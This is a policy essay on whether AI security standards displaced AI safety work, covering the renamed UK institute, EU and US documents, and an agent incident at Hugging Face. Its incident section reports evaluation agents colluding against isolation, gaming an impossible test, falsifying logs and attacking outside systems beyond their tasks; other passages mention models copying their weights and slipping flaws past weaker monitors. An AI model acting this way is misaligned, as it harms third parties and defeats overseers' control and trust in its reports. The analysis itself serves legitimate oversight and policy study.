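### Narrower definitions

If the security label excluded all risks that don't involve an attacker, the AI Security Institute should have dropped misalignment along with bias. The table sorts the 97 blog posts the institute lists from February 2024 to October 2026 by main subject, judging from their titles and summaries.

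| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons, crime and safeguards against misuse | 2 | 21 |
| Loss of control, misalignment and oversight | 1 | 17 |
| Other effects on people and society | 2 | 7 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| General, organisational or about testing methods | 20 | 27 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

The institute was growing and the later period is longer, so every subject could be expected to gain posts. The useful comparison is between subjects. Posts on loss of control and misalignment nearly kept pace with those on misuse, which is hard to reconcile with a security label that pushed them out. (The list isn't complete. It omits the launch of the institute's alignment fund, which would add one more.)

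In March 2025, a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute advertised jobs in its AI control and alignment teams in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. Control means safeguards that still work if an AI system tries to get round them. The institute said control would probably stop working once models became capable enough, so it also wanted research on alignment, which means making models do what people intend. A year later, a minister confirmed in a parliamentary answer that the institute was studying misaligned actions and ways in which AI could evade human control (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*).

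The institute also continued some work on social harms. It studied chatbots' answers to voters, their tendency to flatter users and their effect on productivity at work. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute's study of how AI persuades people had over 76,000 participants and appeared in *Science*. Beaumont, the institute's director, also said it had moved to a "more focused remit", which fits poorly with Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change.

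Bias fared worst, although the post count can't show a fall because no post was mainly about bias in either period. The institute included the career-advice experiment in a general post from February 2024 and planned to build on it, but no later title mentions bias. In *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) didn't mention bias either when describing the institute's work to the House of Lords in October 2025. Lloyd's list included cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

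Securitization theory, which examines what a speaker wants to protect, helps explain the pattern. An agent that turns against its operator resembles a disloyal employee, and mass persuasion resembles foreign propaganda, so officials can present both as threats to the country. A chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy harms those teenagers, but few ministers would call it a threat to the country.

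Some safety researchers had already limited AI safety to catastrophes before the security label also narrowed the subject. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against limiting it this way and says AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A company or government that separates the two can easily keep one and drop the other.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* and blame much of the AI safety field itself. In traditional safety engineering, society decides how much harm is acceptable, and engineers show that a particular system stays within that limit. For example, equipment at Safety Integrity Level 2 may fail at most once in 100 demands, and at level 4 at most once in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this method with tests of general capabilities and vague goals such as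 alignment, and that the British institute has taken a similar approach.

If the critics are right, the institute's alignment work is not evidence that safety survived. Their criticism is strongest for systems with a defined job, such as choosing military targets, where engineers can say what counts as a failure. It is weaker for a general model, which people use in thousands of ways. A general model may also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so someone has to study its tendencies as well as its failure rate.

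### Money

The AI Security Institute's grants don't show a budget squeeze, in which security funds would grow while safety funds shrank. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme offering up to £200,000 per project. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million for alignment research in July 2025, and the total had passed £27 million by February 2026.

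The public contribution is only part of that total. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, and that other backers include foreign governments, companies and charities. The money supports 60 projects in eight countries. These figures exclude the institute's own spending on staff and computing, and security testing could still be taking a growing share of that spending.

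The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a more worrying case. Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, confirmed that Kyle had written to its chair in July 2025 proposing to shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability". Lloyd was answering a question about how the government would protect funding for non-defence AI research. Unless the institute gets more staff and money, it has to take them from existing work to change direction. The letter shows what ministers wanted, but not which safety projects lost money as a result.

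### Experts and committee time

As ETSI's output grew, the safety committees SC 42 and JTC 21 both added projects, and JTC 21's risk management draft advanced as fast as its cybersecurity draft. If security committees were drawing experts away from safety work, the safety committees should have taken on less work.

Work on risk management might still have moved faster if JTC 21 had no security standard to write. Testing this properly would require knowing who attended which meetings and what they would otherwise have worked on.

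Many security and safety specialists aren't interchangeable. Lin and colleagues note that security researchers use tools such as cryptography and models of an attacker's behaviour, while safety researchers work on robustness testing and ethical alignment. A cryptographer who left SC 27 wouldn't be much help with a standard on discrimination. The two fields are more likely to compete for engineers who understand how AI models fail in general, and for delegates from charities and small companies that can afford to send only one person.

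### Secrecy

The institute's blog went from about two posts a month before the renaming to between three and four afterwards, and the institute released free software for testing models and for experiments on AI control. This is evidence against a shift towards secrecy, which would probably have reduced what it published.

The institute's new name can't have caused its secrecy, because it was already secretive when it had "safety" in its name. In February 2024 it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests, and it restricted results that touched on national security.

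Still, a count of posts can't measure what the institute withholds. Beaumont mentions exercises and briefings with national security partners, but outsiders have little way to judge how much safety work these included. Khlaaf and Myers West add that military classification and company secrecy can together prevent anyone outside from checking a system's claimed performance.

### Does "secure" come to mean "safe"?

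If this mechanism operates, buyers or officials will relax their safety checks once a product has passed a security test. Loose language, such as Scott Cadzow's promise of "full confidence" in AI systems, could encourage them to do so. There is no direct evidence that anyone has dropped a safety check, and surveying purchasing managers would be a better way to look for it than rereading the standards.

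Some institutions have guarded against mistaking security for safety. The UK AI Safety Institute said at its founding, and again in 2024, that it would not designate any system as safe. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can't use security compliance to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy or robustness.

At least one politician seems to have avoided the mistake too. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute cannot block a release, so more testing alone would not have been enough.

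### Other reasons for a decline in safety work

Governments were losing interest in regulating AI while they were publishing security standards. In *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, Thian discusses the UK institute's renaming alongside the Trump administration's reversal of Joe Biden's AI safety orders and J. D. Vance's complaint in Paris about "hand-wringing about safety". Thian also mentions that Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in 2023, more than a year before the British security code, so such cuts can happen without security standards.

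The American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drops "safety" without adding "security", so it fits this explanation better than the crowding-out one. The international network of such institutes made a similar change and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Center for AI Policy had told American officials not to waste time on the name, so long as the institute kept working on both misuse and faults in the technology.

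Bias had also become politically awkward. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people now associated "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a "highly partisan issue". The British government wanted good relations with Washington and faster growth at home, so it had reasons to avoid the subject regardless of what ETSI was doing. The word "security" may have given ministers a respectable way to explain a decision they might have made anyway.

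A simpler obstacle to standards for misalignment is that nobody knows how to test for it reliably. In 2024 the institute called AI evaluation a "nascent science" with almost no established best practice. In one experiment it showed at the 2023 summit, a weaker model checked code written by a stronger one and missed about half of the flaws that the stronger model had deliberately inserted. A standards committee can't use results like that to set a pass mark, and it would have had the same trouble if no one had written an AI security standard. Research has grown while safety standards remain scarce, as one would expect if the science is the bottleneck.

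Immature science doesn't explain why ministers removed bias from the institute's work. The institute already had a test that could compare the advice given to richer and poorer teenagers, and had published the results a year earlier.

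## Can security standards carry safety work?

Security work could also help safety work by putting it in a form that governments will accept. Events in 2026 partly support this. Several official documents now cover misaligned AI alongside cyberattacks, and Donald Trump signed one of these documents, although he had revoked his predecessor's AI safety rules. But the documents are mostly voluntary, and none sets a pass mark for misalignment.

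### Why security might be a good vehicle

Many security controls work even if nobody knows why a system misbehaves. Suppose a company's coding agents wrongly delete data 100 times a year, 40 times because of hidden malicious instructions and 60 times through their own mistakes. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious instructions prevents 36 of these deletions, while removing the agents' permission to delete data prevents all 100.

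Other common controls have the same advantage. Logs show what an agent did, whether a hacker or a badly chosen goal caused it. Monitoring gives people a chance to stop the agent, and companies can use incident reports to warn others that use the same model. Controls that keep a thief from copying a model's weights also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

This is especially useful against misalignment, because a company can take away an agent's permissions without a reliable test of its aims.

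The political half of the argument is that governments that resist safety rules will accept security rules. The best example is the United States. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for government review of powerful models. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order on AI "innovation and security" that set up a similar review, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies can now submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release.

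Trump's new review is weaker than Biden's because it is voluntary rather than mandatory. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days' access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The security label may not be the only reason for the new review. PPC Land links Washington's concern to Mythos, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, so officials might have wanted a review by then whatever they called it.

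Security standards can carry safety work well only if the rules that governments accept also keep the controls that apply when there is no attacker. The documents since 2025 vary a lot in whether they keep these controls.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, covers both subjects in one chapter, "Safety and Security" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs describe the code as a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act.

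Developers who sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

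The developer also sends the results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting the model on the market, and must report serious incidents afterward. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines depend on the harm, so they could apply whether a person or a model caused it.

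The drafters also addressed misalignment in the security measures themselves. They class a model as an insider threat, like a dishonest employee, if it tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

The code is good evidence that one document can cover both safety and security. It is weaker evidence that pairing safety with security helps safety gain acceptance, because the AI Act already required developers of these models to deal with systemic risks. The code would probably have covered loss of control even if the chapter's title had not mentioned security.

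### The American request on agents

The United States went further in treating misalignment as a security problem. On 8 January 2026, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, asked the public how to make AI agents secure. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers attacks on models and planted backdoors. It also covers uncompromised models that threaten a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, such as those that exploit a badly specified goal or "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

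So the American government counted misaligned behaviour as a security risk even when no attacker was involved. The purchasing agent that falsified delivery dates to reach its target would qualify, because false dates damage the integrity of the company's records. A chatbot that persuaded a lonely user to stop seeing friends would not qualify, because the records would stay accurate and the system would keep running.

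CAISI asked about agents that disobey their owners but not about the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The controls it asked about would help with misalignment. They included limited permissions, continuous monitoring, human approval for consequential actions, and ways to undo what an agent has done.

In spring 2026, CAISI published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about them hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. These findings concern agent security as a whole, so they don't show how much respondents cared about misalignment.

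No requirement has followed so far, and NIST's planned overlays for agents, the obvious place for one, are still to come.

### Two documents from July 2026

The European Commission published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026. The plan aims for safe use of advanced AI, stronger cybersecurity, and more European AI for cyber defence. The Commission promised to improve its ability to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. It also promised a secure platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and other critical organisations can test AI systems.

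The European Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI creates no new obligations, according to *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* (2026), a note by the law firm REVERA. The plan explains how the Commission will apply existing laws to the cyber risks of advanced models, and the risks it describes come mainly from people who use AI in cyberattacks. Safety could still benefit, because evaluators hired to test whether a model can hack could also test whether it follows instructions, but only if the Commission asks them to.

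The other document, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), is a research agenda that deals with misalignment more directly. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible work on AI security for it. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. Rules for what agents may do ranked third, and provable protection against "specific dangerous or unaligned AI actions", such as copying data out without permission, ranked ninth.

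Research on "AI self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on, came fifth in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness. A security team could prepare for such attacks much as it prepares for a disloyal administrator, by listing what the system can reach and what damage it could do.

Some of the researchers would profit if others took their advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed this, and RAND, the research organisation where several of the researchers work, had independent reviewers check for bias. The rankings also come from a small group chosen for their interest in security, so it's not surprising that none of their top ten priorities concerns discrimination or manipulation.

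### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page accord. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack "in unintended ways".
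2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work.

The part about hacking in unintended ways doesn't depend on an attacker. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

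The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

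All of this remains voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The auditors will check whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they are good enough. If a company's minimum standard is to review its agents' logs once a week, it can pass the audit by doing that, even though an agent can do a lot of damage in an afternoon.

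Another question is who checks the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole". She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but the objection is sensible.

The accord is awkward evidence for the idea that safety work becomes acceptable when it is presented as security. An administration hostile to safety rules signed a text about alignment, but the White House and the companies presented the accord as a safety agreement, so it didn't need a security label.

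Public alarm explains it at least as well. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good. Congressional elections were five weeks away. The hacking incidents did make the danger easier to understand, because they had identifiable victims.

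### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented of these incidents began as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could exploit software flaws. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

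OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

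The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that the automated grader would also check how they had found the answers and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. On 11 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

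No outsider had hijacked the agents or told them to attack. OpenAI wanted to measure their skill, but the agents pursued a passing score instead, so the incident fits the definition of misalignment as well as misbehaviour.

METR's evidence is unusually detailed, but it has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warned that the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR said it had noted any omissions important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

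### Which security duties would have helped?

| Duty | How it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Agents that can't reach one another or outside systems can't attack together | Whether they would look for another way to cheat |
| Log actions | Records let METR reconstruct most of what happened | Whether the records are accurate |
| Monitor behaviour | Agents sent over 1,000 messages in the first few hours, more than two days before the attack | Who has to watch, and when they must stop a test |
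| Report incidents | The victim and other developers can protect themselves | Why the agents attacked |
| Protect model weights | Of little use here, because the agents wanted information about the grader | Whether agents with another goal would try to take the weights |

Limited permissions would have helped the most. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents, so a rule requiring isolation might have changed nothing. Someone also has to test whether the isolation works, preferably with agents that try to get around it.

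There was plenty of time for monitoring to work, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and no human team could have read everything they wrote. AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring, and METR's experience shows that they make mistakes.

More worryingly, the agents looked for ways to falsify the logs of their work because they thought the grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A security team can protect logs by keeping them where agents can't change them, but it will see the need only if it treats the agents as possible attackers.

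A security standard also applies differently to the two companies. Hugging Face faced an attack, so even requirements that depend on an attacker were relevant to it. OpenAI was the source of the attack and had no attacker of its own, so several of those requirements might not have applied to it under a standard like EN 304 223. OpenAI would then have had lighter duties than Hugging Face, even though it could have prevented the break-in more easily.

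Rules that start when a product goes on sale also don't cover models that are only used internally. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A report that developers send to a regulator before release wouldn't cover such a model.

None of these duties requires a company to find out what its agents were trying to achieve. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an early account in The Decoder, says OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the grader. If the agents wanted the solutions, the developer should hide them better. If they were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, the developer should also remove the impossible tasks and look at how training taught the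 agents to value a pass so highly.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones, including how training and working conditions produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or at least review it. Safety research can add the most to a security investigation by studying these motives, because investigators can close the route an agent used without explaining why the agent used it.

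### How did regulators and courts classify it?

Authorities haven't agreed on whether the break-in was a security failure or a safety failure. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information under the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions cover both security and safety, as the EU's code does.

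Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, warned that incidents such as the attack by "rogue" OpenAI agents were likely to recur. In an open letter, three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, described attacks on European systems with a safety term, "loss-of-control incidents". The signatories wanted the Commission to use its full powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market, and wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about themselves.

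In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). This is closer to a safety claim, because the state blames the company that built the agents for the danger they posed to others. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on the suit or classified it as a safety or security matter.

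### Can the definition of security be widened?

One reply to critics of security standards is that committees can change what counts as a threat. This change has already begun outside the formal standards.

| Document | Does it cover misalignment without an attacker? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes, as loss of control | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| NIST's request, January 2026 | Yes, if it threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity | Request for comments |
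| EU action plan, July 2026 | Only indirectly, through model evaluations | No new obligations |
| *AI Security Priorities*, July 2026 | Yes, including attacks by AI on its own infrastructure | Research agenda |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, including unintended hacking | Voluntary |

OWASP's list of risks for agents and version 3.0 of TC260's framework have made similar changes. None of these documents is a formal standard, and a company usually faces no penalty for ignoring their wider definition. The EU code comes closest to legal force, because a developer that doesn't follow it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

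Safety bodies have also borrowed from security. A companion report to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, followed by traceable identity and auditability. Later principles include resistance to attacks, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. A government comfortable with the word "safety" can therefore adopt the same controls without calling them security.

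A wider definition in EN 304 223 would oblige companies to analyse their agents' own misbehaviour in advance. The six companies in the White House accord could similarly write minimum standards in January that require them to stop a test when agents leave their assigned tasks. An auditor could check whether they had stopped it.

A requirement about a model's aims is much harder to write. The companies have promised to monitor alignment, but auditors have no agreed way to measure it. A simple test might also fail because agents can change their behaviour to suit the check they expect, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

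Widening the definition of security also helps with some harms much more than others. Misaligned agents break into computers and corrupt records, and security teams already protect both. But a recruitment tool can discriminate without doing either. Security could cover discrimination only if it came to mean protecting people's rights, which would make it hard to distinguish from safety.

The EU code treats manipulation more strictly than discrimination, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. Early drafts gave fundamental rights a similar place. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved them to a secondary category, which developers need to consider only if they identify a risk. The drafters argued that developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use, so the companies that build products on those models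 should take responsibility. That argument is reasonable for recruitment tools, but the AI Act's requirements for such tools don't start until December 2027.
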